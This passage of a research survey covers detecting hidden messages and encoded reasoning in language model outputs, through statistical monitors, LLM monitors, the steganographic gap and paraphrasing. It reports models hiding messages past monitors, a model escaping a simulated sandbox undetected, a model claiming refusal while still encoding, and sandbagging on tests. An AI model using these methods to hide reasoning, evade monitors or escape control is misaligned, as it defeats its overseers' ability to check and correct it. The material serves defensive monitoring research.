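Their attacks also begin with the first monitored response. The monitor estimates the event rate from its whole history, so a long innocent period can delay detection. Suppose 10,000 innocent responses trigger an event 5% of the time, the bound is 10%, and an attack then raises the rate to 30%. The overall average stays below the bound for another 2,500 responses, during which the monitor bets nothing on that event. Estimating the rate from only the last few hundred responses would largely solve this. It would also preserve the guarantee, which requires only that the monitor fix each bet before seeing the response and keep it within the limits.

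### Conformal calibration for a single response

A companion paper by the same three researchers, *A conformal layer for fixed-seed LLM inference verification*, is due to appear at a workshop in December 2026. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues say it addresses calibration for the same attacks and data. Its method adjusts the token test so that the false-alarm rate is the same at low-entropy and high-entropy positions. With one threshold for all tokens, most false alarms would probably fall at high-entropy positions, where near-ties are more common.

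The paper also tests single responses, with an error guarantee for one look at the data. Conformal methods generally rank a new item's score among the scores of innocent calibration items. If only 2 of 999 innocent responses score at least as high as a new one, its p-value is (2 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.3%. The guarantee holds for any shape of score distribution, as long as the new response comes from the same source as the calibration responses.

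Such a test could catch the concentrated payloads that the e-process might miss, because its score can reflect both the number of mismatches in a response and their size. But its false-positive rate can't go below one in n + 1, where n is the number of calibration responses. With 125 calibration responses, the minimum is 0.8% per response, and a rate of one in 10,000 would require 9,999. The rate also applies to each response separately, so false alarms accumulate with traffic. The e-process limits them over its whole run.

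## Language models as monitors

When a model hides a message on its own, seed replay does not help, because a trusted copy of the model would write the same text. The company can instead ask a second language model whether the text looks suspicious. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, says this is typical for AI agents, which use tools to carry out long tasks. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), it describes one frontier agent reviewing another's actions and written reasoning.

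Unlike the fine-tuned detectors described earlier, a prompted monitor needs no labelled examples of hidden messages. It can also assess meaning, so it may flag an answer that reads smoothly but strays from the question. However, it still relies on the text, so it cannot detect a scheme whose output follows the model's probabilities exactly.

### What the monitor reads

The monitor needs at least the text, and usually the task as well, since a paragraph about lakes is normal in travel advice but strange in a recipe. Karpov (2026), in *NEST*, and an October 2026 study by Tailor and colleagues both evaluated monitors given only the text and the task, without the secret message or the rule for encoding it. The Tailor study also separates a sender's success in hiding a message from a receiver's success in reading it.

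Tailor and colleagues told their senders to work out step by step how to hide the message and then write the answer. Their monitor saw only the answer, so the results apply to monitors that cannot see the sender's reasoning, which could reveal far more.

Showing a monitor the model's reasoning does not always help. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) covers a simulated security test in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of rule violations by GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it read only the actions and 51% when it also read the full reasoning. OpenAI's documentation gives neither the number of records nor a reason for the increase. The reasoning may have contained plausible excuses for actions that looked bad on their own. In other tests that Exame mentions, reading the reasoning exposed problems that the actions alone did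 not. These tests concern misbehaviour in general, not hidden messages, but a company should at least compare its monitor's results with and without the reasoning before choosing a version.

The company can also show the monitor several innocent answers to the same task from the same model. Models often produce patterns, such as long lists or repeated phrases, that another model might mistake for a code. Reference answers show which patterns are normal, but they also give the monitor more text to process. If the model may hide messages on its own, the company has to be confident that the reference answers are innocent before using them to detect hidden messages. Anwar and colleagues object to this circularity.

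The monitor's results also depend on how the question is worded. Tailor and colleagues asked broadly about unusual, unnatural or unrelated content, while Karpov asked specifically about hidden reasoning and listed signs to look for. The specific question directs the monitor to the right features, but it may also lead the monitor to find such signs in innocent text. Measuring that effect requires a test on innocent answers.

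### Turning suspicion into a decision

Karpov's monitor returned a yes-or-no verdict with a confidence between 0 and 1. Tailor and colleagues used a suspicion score from 0 to 10, where 0 means completely normal and 7 or more means clearly unnatural. These numbers are not probabilities, so a score of 7 does not mean a 70% chance of a hidden message. The same score can also be common for one model's innocent answers and rare for another's.

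The company therefore has to calibrate the threshold on innocent answers from the model it monitors. As with the earlier tests, a few hundred answers are not enough to set it for a target of one false alarm in 10,000.

A coarse scale also limits which false-positive rates the company can choose. If 3% of innocent answers score 10 out of 10, no threshold on that scale gives a false-positive rate between zero and 3%. The company could score each text several times and average the results, which produces finer gradations and reduces random variation in the scores. Averaging does not remove a consistent mistake, such as scoring one writing style too high.

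Measuring missed messages is harder because the company needs examples that it knows contain hidden messages. AISI faced a similar problem with a monitor for cheating in its own tests. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false positives, then used cases of cheating that people had identified by hand to estimate the share that the monitor missed. Because the monitor may still miss some cases, AISI treats its counts as lower bounds. For hidden messages, examples identified by hand would probably make a monitor look better than it is, since people find only the messages they notice.

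In published evaluations, researchers tell a model to hide a message so that they know which texts contain one. But a model that is told to hide a message may behave differently from one that does so without being told to.

### When messages got past the monitor

Zolkowski, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues (2025) ran an early evaluation of this kind in *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs*. Under ordinary conditions, the frontier models of mid-2025 could not hide even short messages without the monitor detecting them. They had some success when the sender and receiver could agree on an encoding scheme and the sender could prepare the message in a scratchpad that the monitor did not read.

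Hiding reasoning was harder than hiding a message. The models had to solve a toy maze task in encoded steps while appearing to write about something else. They showed some ability to reason this way but could rarely disguise the reasoning well enough to fool the monitor. Karpov interprets the maze results as evidence that the models cannot reason steganographically.

Karpov's own evaluation covers 28 models from six families, up to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Karpov names four kinds of hidden task: arithmetic, school mathematics, a maze and counting. All 28 models took the counting task, in which the sender encoded a short sequence of numbers in its answer to an everyday question. Karpov switched off the models' internal reasoning where possible, so they had to do the work in the visible text.

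Claude Opus 4.5 did best. With four digits to hide, it encoded 92% of the numbers correctly. It got the whole sequence right in 54% of attempts with four digits, 54% with eight and none with 16. A digit carries at most 3.3 bits, so one successful eight-digit answer of 108 words hid no more than about 0.18 bits per token. The true figure is lower because the numbers followed a regular pattern.

The prompt specified the sequence, so the counting task tested encoding more than reasoning. Five models made 83 attempts at arithmetic and school mathematics problems, and no attempt both solved the problem and hid a correct solution. Two attempts by GPT-5.2 ended with the right number, but the encoded text made no sense, which suggests that the model had solved the problem internally.

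These results are of little use for judging the monitor. Each model's texts went to a monitor using the same model. Karpov lists evasion among the quantities measured, but the results include neither detection rates nor false-positive rates, so the 54% success rate in encoding can't be read as the chance of escaping notice.

### Messages that looked cleaner than innocent text

Tailor and colleagues' main collection contains 7,200 answers by Claude-Haiku-4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.5-Flash, which hid short phrases using six encoding rules. A larger comparison adds two rules and three small open models, for 48 combinations of model and rule. In this comparison, each model monitored its own answers. For each combination, they compared the suspicion scores of 400 answers written to hide a message with those of 400 innocent answers.

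In eight of the 48 combinations, the AUC was below 0.5, so the monitor tended to rate innocent answers as more suspicious than those with hidden messages. The table lists these eight, with the share of messages that a receiver running the same model recovered.

| Sender and monitor | Hidden message | Messages recovered | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | Phrase, simpler rule | 79% | 0.33 |
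| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | Phrase, harder rule | 72% | 0.48 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 4 bits | 99% | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Phrase, simpler rule | 60% | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Phrase, harder rule | 9% | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 4 bits | 76% | 0.36 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | Phrase, harder rule | 95% | 0.25 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 4 bits | 100% | 0.28 |

A low suspicion score is evidence of evasion only if the answer contains a message. GPT-5.4-mini mostly failed to apply the harder rule, and a check of the text confirmed a correctly encoded phrase in fewer than 5% of its answers. Its monitor may have found nothing odd because most of the answers contained no message. Gemini-3.5-Flash's last result is much stronger evidence of evasion, since all 400 messages were received.

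Tailor and colleagues report AUC and a few averages, but no detection rate at a fixed threshold. For that Gemini-3.5-Flash result, the averages are enough to put limits on the detection and false-alarm rates. Answers with a message had a mean score of 0.47, so a monitor that flagged scores of 4 or higher would catch at most 12% of them. Innocent answers had a mean of 2.47 and a median of 1, so the same monitor would wrongly flag at least 6% of them.

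The payloads were small. The phrases came from a list of 412, so someone who has the list needs fewer than 9 bits to identify one. At 4 bits per answer, sending a random password of eight lower-case letters would take ten answers. In a 200-token answer, 4 bits is 0.02 bits per token, similar to the rate still available to a sender on a compromised server under seed replay.

It is unclear why the innocent answers scored higher. Instructions to look normal may have made the senders' answers unusually plain. The innocent answers also responded to different questions from the same source, and some of those questions may have led to odder replies. Tailor and colleagues warn that the low scores do not prove the messages are undetectable.

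In principle, the company could flag answers that look too clean, just as a perplexity test needs a lower limit as well as an upper one. This would work poorly on single answers, because many answers without hidden messages also get the lowest score, 0. A fall in the average from about 2.5 to 0.5 over many answers to a known mix of questions would be easy to notice, but it might mean only that the model had started writing more carefully.

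A monitor's performance can vary widely even on text from the same model under the same rule. Under one rule, Gemini-3.5-Flash hid its phrases in two ways that the instructions had not specified. The monitor's AUC was 0.98 for answers that used one method and 0.72 for answers that used the other. The first group includes a paragraph about a sports league made up of short words that barely fit together, so a high score is unsurprising. If the scores followed normal distributions with equal spread, a threshold with a 1% false-positive rate would catch about 72% of the first group and 7% of the second. At a 0.01% false-positive rate, those figures would fall to about 21% and 0.2%. The two groups answered partly different questions, so the hiding method may not explain the whole gap.

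### Finding a code and reading it

A monitor that can also read the hidden message gives the company much stronger evidence than a suspicion score does. But models vary widely in how well they can read a code, even when they have the decoding rule.

Tailor and colleagues gave three receivers the same instructions and the same 158 answers, nearly all written by Gemini-3.5-Flash. Gemini-3.5-Flash recovered 157 of the hidden messages, GPT-5.4-mini recovered 19, and Claude-Haiku-4.5 recovered one. A company that chose a monitor from a different model family to avoid shared blind spots could therefore end up with one that cannot recover the sender's hidden messages.

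Most of the difficulty lay in extracting the code from the text. On 72 answers covering six kinds of pattern, Claude-Haiku-4.5 recovered 5 messages with the original instructions and 57 once the researchers explained how to extract the code. GPT-5.4-mini improved from 16 to 30. When the researchers supplied the extracted code, GPT-5.4-mini decoded all 72 messages exactly and Claude-Haiku-4.5 decoded 56. For the two hardest patterns, the models extracted the code correctly in only one of 48 attempts, even when given the method and the relevant passage.

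A short program can easily count letters and positions, so a monitor would probably gain more from being able to run code than from a moderately stronger model. Tailor and colleagues used such programs to find 706 answers containing messages that their original checks had missed. The same programs found no match when the researchers looked for the wrong message in 1,500 answers, which puts the rate of chance matches below about 0.2%.

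That rate does not apply to a real monitor. The researchers knew the secret message and only had to check whether it was there. A monitor without the message would have to try every pattern on every passage and decide whether any of the output looked meaningful, and each attempt adds another chance of a false alarm. The researchers also found some of the patterns only after studying the answers, so a new sender could use a pattern that the programs do not cover.

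A language model's claim to have read a message also needs checking. The researchers changed one character of the hidden phrase in 58 answers. Gemini-3.5-Flash returned the altered phrase in only 4 cases and the original in 44. It seems to have filled in the more plausible phrase, perhaps because many of the alterations were misspellings. A monitor that does this could report a sensible message that the text does not contain. The company can guard against this by asking the monitor for its extraction method and running that method as a program.

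### Traits that pass through training data

Sometimes no passage contains a message that anyone could read. In *Subliminal Learning*, for example, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write long lists of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a second model on the rest. The second model also acquired the trait.

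Language models prompted to inspect the data could not reliably detect the trait. Putting the examples into a model's prompt did not reveal it either, so the effect depended on training. The effect also did not appear when the two models had different base models. Cloud, Le and colleagues explain this with a theorem. If two networks share their starting weights, a small step of training the second on any output of the first moves the second towards the first.

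By the usual definition of steganography, the trait is a side effect of training and not a hidden message. The first model doesn't have to encode anything deliberately, and the second doesn't extract anything it could repeat as text.

Someone could still use the effect to send a hidden message. If two people agree on 16 possible traits, the choice of trait conveys 4 bits. Those bits are spread over thousands of training examples, so each example carries very little hidden information, but the consequences could be serious if the trait is harmful. A definition based on what a text does to its recipient would also include cases where nobody intended to send a message, and a company that buys training data would care more about the result than the intention.

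The failure of the prompted monitors is less surprising given how thinly the evidence is spread across the dataset. A model with the trait may be almost exactly as likely to produce a given list of numbers as a model without it. But the two models' output distributions differ, so Cachin's divergence is not zero. A prompted monitor has neither model's probabilities. An analyst with both the base model and a version trained to have the suspected trait could add up the difference in surprisal over the whole dataset, but would have to guess which trait to test for.

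### Whether stronger monitors keep pace

Better models make better monitors, but they may also be better at hiding messages. In Karpov's results, the share of numbers encoded correctly, averaged over all lengths, rose from 43% for Claude Opus 4 to 45% for Opus 4.1 and 55% for Opus 4.5. The smaller Haiku models improved from 9% for version 3 to 20% for version 4.5. But GPT-4.1 did better than the newer GPT-5 models, which often refused. Refusals did not always prevent encoding. In 6 of 644 attempts, GPT-5.2 announced that it would not encode anything and then partly encoded the sequence anyway.

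The monitor will probably keep an advantage, because the sender has to encode a message while writing a convincing answer, and the monitor only has to detect the message. The company can also choose the newest model as its monitor, run it several times on each text and give it tools. The sender often gets one attempt and has no way to test it against the monitor. Karpov's mathematics results support this expectation, since every model failed when the hidden task became difficult.

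One argument against using language models as monitors is that the same skill helps the sender, since a model that can recognise awkward phrasing in another model's text can avoid it in its own. In the comparison by Tailor and colleagues, sender and monitor were always the same model, so a stronger monitor always faced a stronger sender. All eight combinations with an AUC below 0.5 came from the three commercial models. This is consistent with the sender gaining at least as much as the monitor, but the small open models often failed to follow the rules or wrote out the message without hiding it, which made them easy to catch.

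Neither Karpov nor Tailor and colleagues compared monitors of different strengths on the same texts, which would test the disagreement directly. A useful experiment would show the same answers to older, equal and newer monitors, each with a threshold calibrated to the same false-positive rate. It would need monitors from several families, because a newer model from the sender's own family might share the sender's blind spots. AISI raised this concern about GPT-6.2 Astra's checks on GPT-6 Astra, according to Exame.

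A company may have tested an older, weaker model for longer and so have more reason to trust it as a monitor, an advantage that such an experiment would not measure. A copy of the sender might recognise the code and not report it, particularly if it shares whatever tendency led the sender to hide the message. Using the older model as a first screen and a stronger one on a random sample would make the company less dependent on either.

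The most recent evidence is about monitoring agents in general. In AISI's December 2026 report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected. In the report's least protected simulated sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm from a monitor that read only its actions in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to conceal or takes long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

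The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, so about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. The developer's safeguards were also switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, which fits the argument that monitors have an advantage when tasks are difficult. Jordan Taylor, the report's first author, similarly wrote in a personal comment that models that deliberately misbehave can usually be caught today, and that rising capability is the main threat to catching them.

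A monitor that sees only the text cannot detect a message hidden with an exact scheme, however capable it is. Models that encode messages by deliberately choosing their words are probably far from this level of secrecy. An agent that can run code might reach it sooner, because a program can apply a scheme that the model could not carry out unaided. Rippin and colleagues (2026), cited by Tailor and colleagues, argue that tools make undetectable steganography possible between agents. A monitor that also sees the agent's tool calls could still notice the program that produced the text.

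## Testing what a text enables instead of how it looks

Most of the tests so far compare a text with some standard of innocent text, such as the model's own probabilities or a set of reference answers. Chains of thought have no agreed standard, because normal reasoning varies with a model's training. Anwar and colleagues therefore test what readers can do with the text instead.

A model that encodes its reasoning presumably does so to improve its performance on some task, such as passing a difficult unit test, so the hidden content should eventually affect its results. A reader who can decode the text should then gain more from it than an equally able reader who can't.

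### Usable information and the steganographic gap

Encryption can leave all of a text's information in place, in Shannon's sense, and still make it useless to anyone without the key. Anwar and colleagues measure usable information instead, which is the improvement in a reader's results from seeing the text:

usable information = score with the text − score without it

The monitor chooses a task and a way to score it, such as the share of correct answers. In the formal definition, both scores are the best that any reader of a given type could achieve. A French text contains no usable information for readers who know only English.

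The test needs two readers. The receiver may know the code, while the sentinel is a trusted model of similar ability that does not. The steganographic gap is the difference in what they gain:

gap = usable information for the receiver − usable information for the sentinel

Suppose several models answer the same questions with and without a suspect chain of thought. The normalised gap is the gap divided by the receiver's gain, and it is at most 1.

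| Reader | Correct without the text | Correct with the text | Usable information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver | 40% | 90% | 50 points |
| Sentinel of equal ability | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| Weaker sentinel | 5% | 57% | 52 points |

With the equally able sentinel, the gap is 30 percentage points and the normalised gap is 0.6, so the sentinel misses 60% of what the receiver gains from the text. With the weaker sentinel, the gap is −2 points. A weak sentinel can mask a code in this way because it starts so low that it gains more from the text than the receiver does, even though it still scores far below the receiver.

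The gap is a property of a batch of texts and doesn't measure the rate at which they carry hidden information. One hidden bit can produce a large gap if a decision depends on it, while a large payload unrelated to the task produces no gap.

The measured gap also varies by chance. It combines four scores, so with n questions and independent errors, its standard error is at most 1/√n. To detect a gap 90% of the time with a false-positive rate of one in 10,000 per audit, the monitor needs the true gap to be about 5.0 standard errors. A 30-point gap therefore requires up to about 280 questions, or (5.0/0.3)², and a 5-point gap requires up to 10,000 questions.

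### Experiments with planted codes

In the simplest experiment, Qwen2.5-14B wrote out its reasoning on school mathematics, multiple-choice questions and sequences of coin flips. The receiver saw the original reasoning, while the sentinel saw a version with a varying share of the words in rot13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. When the sentinel was the same model, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 when no words were ciphered to 1 when all were. A sentinel with only 3 billion weights produced negative gaps when few words were ciphered, as in the example above.

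This mainly confirms that the measure works as intended, since anyone can see that rot13 is not ordinary English. The result also depends on using a mid-sized sentinel. *All Code, No Thought* (Guo et al., 2026) found that frontier models reason accurately in rot13 but struggle with less common ciphers. A frontier sentinel could presumably read most of the ciphered text, which would shrink the gap.

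Anwar and colleagues next used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results, to train models to use codewords for heads and tails. One model learned two codewords, another learned those and two more, and a third reasoned openly.

| Codewords the receiver uses | Codewords the sentinel knows | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

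A sentinel that knew two of four codewords did much better than one that knew none of two, although both were missing two codewords. Presumably a reader who knows part of a code can work out the rest from context. Giving the sentinel more time to reason also narrowed the gap and let it work out the codewords more often.

In a more realistic experiment, GPT-4.1 learned from 2,000 to 6,000 examples to write its reasoning in a cipher. The model had to solve programming problems while inserting a backdoor activated by a secret input, and the readers had to recover that input from the reasoning. The gap grew with training. It was larger with sentinels based on GPT-5 than with those based on GPT-4.1, so a newer model is not necessarily a better sentinel. Anwar and colleagues suggest that models from the receiver's family may be able to partly decode its cipher, or that stricter guardrails limited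 GPT-5's performance.

The task matters as much as the sentinel. Rot13 leaves digits unchanged, so a sentinel could still use ciphered reasoning to answer questions that depended on numbers, and the gap stayed near zero. The gap rose sharply on Rot13 reasoning when the task was to find remarks showing evaluation awareness.

A zero gap doesn't mean a text is harmless. In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications and then decided each loan from its summary. The training data made the decision depend on the applicant's nationality, and the model learned to signal the decision through the summary's tone. The summary raised the trained model's accuracy by 11 points and its untrained base model's by about 22, to about 88% for both, which gives a normalised gap of −1.

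Anwar and colleagues consider this result correct because any capable reader can pick up the tone and no private code is involved. A bank would still want to know that its loan decisions depended on nationality. The researchers also cite earlier work in which a model trained for much longer moved from an open code to a private one, which did produce a gap.

Casual readers can also miss messages that produce no gap. Clubic's *Une IA d’Anthropic cache un message dans les étoiles* describes a test in which Claude Fable 5.1 hid 50 short sentences in pictures, with no shared key. A second session of Fable recovered 39, and GPT-6 Astra recovered 44. With Fable as receiver and Astra as sentinel, the gap would be −10 points. However, both decoders had been told that a picture might contain a message, and models do not necessarily look for one unprompted.

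### The claim about perfectly secure schemes

Anwar and colleagues claim that their approach can detect even perfectly secure steganography, which no test of the text alone can do. The argument is sound in principle, because their monitor also observes what a reader with the key does. Suppose a perfectly secure scheme hides the answer to a yes-or-no question in 500 tokens of text. The receiver answers every question correctly and the sentinel only half of them. The gap in accuracy is 50 percentage points, even though the text carries only 0.002 hidden bits per token.

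They also connect the gap to Cachin's definition of security. In this special case, half the texts carry messages, the task is to identify them, and the receiver always knows the answer. The normalised gap is then

1 − TV

where TV is the total variation distance between innocent and message-carrying texts. A perfectly secure scheme has a normalised gap of 1. A scheme whose texts never resemble innocent ones has a gap of 0, because the sentinel can identify them too.

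This result shows that a message being "well hidden" means the same thing in both theories. It does not provide a detector, because scoring the readers would require the monitor to already know which texts carry messages.

The experiments don't test the claim either, because they use ciphers, codewords and other planted signals that change how the text looks. Detecting an exact scheme by what its text enables would require a receiver that uses the key during the test and a task that the payload helps with.

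### When the monitor has no reader who can decode

When a server is compromised or a model is trained to leak secrets, the receiver is normally an outsider whom the monitor cannot test. If the monitor instead tests two equally able models that lack the key, both gain the same amount from the text, so the gap between them is zero no matter how much data the text hides.

A monitor has an easier task when a model encodes its own reasoning, because the receiver is the model itself, which the monitor can run. artkpv, in *artkpv s shortform*, points out that without a private key or a decoding function hidden from the monitor, anyone could recover the secret by feeding the encoded text back to the same model, even without understanding the code.

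However, the model could deliberately do badly on the test, which researchers call sandbagging. Anwar and colleagues think this would be harder than in ordinary evaluations, because ignoring the reasoning altogether would look suspicious. The model would have to match the sentinel's score without knowing which sentinel the monitor had chosen. This seems somewhat optimistic, since a model that used the plain meaning of the text and ignored the code might score about the same as a sentinel of equal ability without any calculation. Fine-tuning a copy of the model to do its best on the task could help, and Anwar and colleagues mention fine-tuning as a way to measure ability more accurately.

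They also prove that the gap has two blind spots. One occurs when the test leaves out information that the model will have later. For example, suppose the correct answer is a bit Y, and the receiver will eventually see an unrelated random bit W. The payload is 1 if Y and W differ and 0 if they match.

| Y | W | Payload |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

During a test without W, even a receiver who decodes the payload perfectly learns nothing about Y, so the gap is zero. Once the receiver also sees W, it can work out Y with certainty. W could be something on a web page that an agent visits later, or the model's awareness that the test is over. A test therefore has to reproduce the conditions of real use as closely as possible, which is difficult for agents with tools and internet access.

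The other blind spot is that any finite set of tasks will show no gap for a payload unrelated to all of them, even if the payload could be valuable for another task. Anwar and colleagues recommend choosing a range of tasks that represent specific threats. A company worried about sabotage, for example, could test whether reasoning helps a reader find a backdoor. This approach still misses a message that the receiver acts on only after the test ends.

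### Paraphrasing as a limit on the payload

In paraphrasing, a trusted model rewrites the text while preserving its meaning, and other models see only the new version. Information that depended on the original wording should then disappear. The monitor does not need a reader who knows the code.

Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models from hiding their reasoning*, first showed that hidden reasoning could help a model. They fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 on 2,000 examples to give the answer a user would prefer, based on a description from which the user's politics were hard to infer. Versions that answered immediately or after a random introduction did poorly, but one that learned to choose an introduction according to the intermediate reasoning did reasonably well.

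They then measured how much hidden data survives paraphrasing. One program answered a question while hiding random bits in the answer, GPT-3.5 paraphrased the answer, and another program tried to recover the bits. A judge also rated the answers before and after paraphrasing, since paraphrasing is of little use if it ruins them.

Roger and Greenblatt tried several hiding methods, including two based on watermarks. All the paraphrasers reduced the payload substantially. The most effective paraphraser on mathematics questions was given the question and kept only what was relevant to it. Only two hiding methods got more than a negligible payload past it.

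Their paper puts the remaining payload at no more than 3 bits per kilobyte under the right conditions, or about 0.012 bits per token. The answers averaged about 750 bytes, so each could carry roughly 2 bits. At that rate, stealing a 1-terabyte model through 1,000 gigabytes of text a day would take about seven years. This estimate holds only if the text passes through a paraphraser that the attacker does not control.

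That limit applies to the methods and models of 2023 and is not a proven bound on every scheme. Roger and Greenblatt used human-written programs to hide the data, which may overstate what a model could do unaided, but they also warn that more advanced models might find better methods. The paraphraser measurably lowered the quality of answers with no hidden data. Roger and Greenblatt estimated that, at the time, using GPT-3.5 to paraphrase GPT-4's output added 5% to the price and 50% to the delay.

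Some choices are difficult for any paraphraser to change. For example, it may be unable to replace a large prime number that a program needs for encryption, or to determine whether two function calls can be swapped safely. The company could limit the information in such choices by requiring standard cryptographic libraries and a fixed coding style.

The acceptable amount of remaining payload depends on the threat. If a text can carry only 2 hidden bits per kilobyte and a model can read at most 100 kilobytes at once, the model receives at most 200 hidden bits. Roger and Greenblatt argue that this limit would prevent many attacks that depend on complicated instructions. But a single bit may be enough to signal several models to act at the same time.

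### Why information in the meaning survives

A faithful paraphrase preserves meaning, so it also preserves any message carried by the meaning. In the experiment with *The Three-Body Problem* described earlier, about 0.74 bits of the 3 hidden in each sentence survived paraphrasing, assuming the decoder's errors were spread evenly over the seven wrong answers. With sentences of 100 bytes, that would be about 7 bits per kilobyte, more than twice the 2023 limit.

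Anwar and colleagues tested this more systematically with loan summaries. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to signal an applicant's nationality in six ways, and the nationality determined the correct decision. The applicant's finances alone predicted the decision about 70% of the time. On the original summaries, the receiver was right every time with all six signals.

They then paraphrased 1,000 summaries per signal with each of two prompts. The mild prompt was adapted from one Roger wrote for mathematical reasoning. The aggressive prompt told the model to change formatting, word choice and sentence structure. Each summary carried one hidden bit before paraphrasing. The table's estimates of how much of that bit remains assume that both nationalities are equally common and that errors are equally likely in either direction.

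| What carries the signal | Receiver's accuracy after mild paraphrase | After aggressive paraphrase | Hidden bits left per summary after aggressive paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital letters in headings | 100% | 61% | 0.04 |
| Type of list | 96% | 74% | 0.17 |
| Choice between two similar words | 84% | 38% | 0.04 |
| Active or passive voice | 50% | 52% | 0.00 |
| Invented risk categories | 100% | 95% | 0.71 |
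| Positive or negative view of the same facts | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

The mild paraphraser fully removed only the signal carried by the choice between active and passive voice. The aggressive one disrupted all four signals in formatting and wording, but had little effect on the two signals in meaning. The 38% accuracy for word choice is below chance, which suggests that the paraphraser often replaced one word with the other. A receiver who knew this could reverse its answers and be right 62% of the time.

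Aggressive paraphrasing also damaged legitimate content. A language model classified 16% of the aggressive paraphrases as having altered or lost relevant information, compared with 3% of the mild ones. In one example, annual expenses of $18,742 became monthly expenses of the same amount. On summaries with no hidden signal, aggressive paraphrasing lowered a sentinel's accuracy from 69% to 66%. Its accuracy on applications that should be rejected fell more, from 67% to 59%, because vague wording hid financial problems.

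The sentinel had learned to judge loans from 1,500 ordinary summaries. On the original summaries, the steganographic gap ranged from 27 to 52 points across all six signals. After aggressive paraphrasing, it was still 42 and 30 points for the two signals carried by the summaries' meaning, so measuring the gap revealed a code that paraphrasing had not removed.

One of these measurements also shows how a false alarm could arise. With the signal in the headings, the sentinel was right only 48% of the time, a gap of 52 points. The summaries were written in a style unfamiliar to the sentinel, which led it to approve too many loans. When the researchers had it rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose to 65%, so about 17 points of the gap came from its difficulty with the style. A model that hides no message but uses unusual formatting could presumably produce a gap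 of that size.

After aggressive paraphrasing, the gap fell to −32 points for word choice and −21 for active or passive voice. The receiver had learned to rely on the signal, so it did badly once paraphrasing removed it. The sentinel could still use the financial information, as a receiver of equal ability could have. The negative values reflect a poorly adapted receiver, and such a receiver could also lead a monitor to underestimate a code that partly survives.

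A monitor can also train a paraphraser to translate a code into plain language. Anwar and colleagues did this for the coin-flip codewords, rewarding a small model when its paraphrase reduced the gap without changing the receiver's answer. The paraphrases nearly eliminated the gap by making the information usable to the sentinel. Training such a paraphraser requires a suitable task and a receiver, so the monitor must still choose the right task.

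### Training a model on paraphrased reasoning

Paraphrasing can also test whether a model depends on hidden information. According to artkpv, an experiment in 2023 paraphrased between 20% and 100% of a large model's chain of thought and found no sign of steganographic reasoning. Worse performance after paraphrasing would not prove that a model relied on hidden information, because the model may do worse when it is not used to the new wording.

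In 2025, Roger, by then at Anthropic, addressed this by fine-tuning two copies of a base model. One copy learned from the reasoning of a version of that model trained by reinforcement learning, and the other from a different model's paraphrases of that reasoning. If the reasoning contained a useful code that paraphrasing removed, the copy trained on paraphrases should do worse.

Roger found no loss of performance for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and took this as some evidence that the model did not encode hidden reasoning. Anthropic later used the same approach on Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anwar and colleagues, Anthropic was the only frontier developer to have publicly reported tests for encoded reasoning as of April 2026.

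If the two copies perform equally well, the reasoning may contain no code, the code may have survived paraphrasing, or neither copy may have learned to use it. The second explanation is hard to dismiss because the mild paraphraser in the loan experiment left five of six signals at least partly readable. A drop in performance is also ambiguous, because the paraphraser may have removed legitimate reasoning steps. Roger acknowledged that both the paraphrasing and the retraining make the results harder to interpret.

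Anwar and colleagues go further and call the method a poor way to test for encoded reasoning. Their evidence is strongest against treating equal performance as proof that there is no code. But they planted simple signals in loan summaries, and mathematical reasoning probably offers fewer ways to hide information in the meaning. Codes that develop during reinforcement learning may also be less clear-cut than these planted signals and easier to disrupt. They also tested only the paraphrasing step. Planting a known code in mathematical reasoning and running the whole procedure would show more directly how often the procedure misses a code.

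### Testing for the ability through transfer learning

Before looking for hidden messages in a model's text, a developer may want to know whether the model can reason steganographically. Karpov concludes that current models can do only the simplest forms of this reasoning and that it is not yet necessary to monitor agents for steganography. Karpov still recommends continued testing because the models' abilities are improving.

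In *Detecting Steganographic Reasoning Capability via Transfer Learning Effects* (4 December 2026), Shiromani and three co-authors propose using transfer learning to test whether a model can reason steganographically. Transfer occurs when training on one task changes performance on another. It can reveal existing skills because a model usually learns a task faster if it already has part of the skill required.

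Such evidence is indirect because faster learning can also result from general ability or from similarities between the tasks. A convincing test therefore needs control tasks that are equally difficult but require no hidden reasoning. Even a clear positive result would show only that a model is capable of hidden reasoning. It would not identify which texts contain hidden messages or give a false-positive rate for monitoring texts.

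The work is a post on LessWrong, a discussion forum, and has not been peer-reviewed. Shiromani and co-authors have published their code and experimental results, so other researchers can check the analysis and repeat it on other models.

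## The cost of false alarms and the capacity that remains

The number of false alarms a monitor raises depends on its false-positive rate and on how much innocent text it checks. In an invented example, a service sends ten million responses a day, ten of which carry a payload. The monitor wrongly flags one in 10,000 innocent responses and catches nine of the ten that carry a payload.

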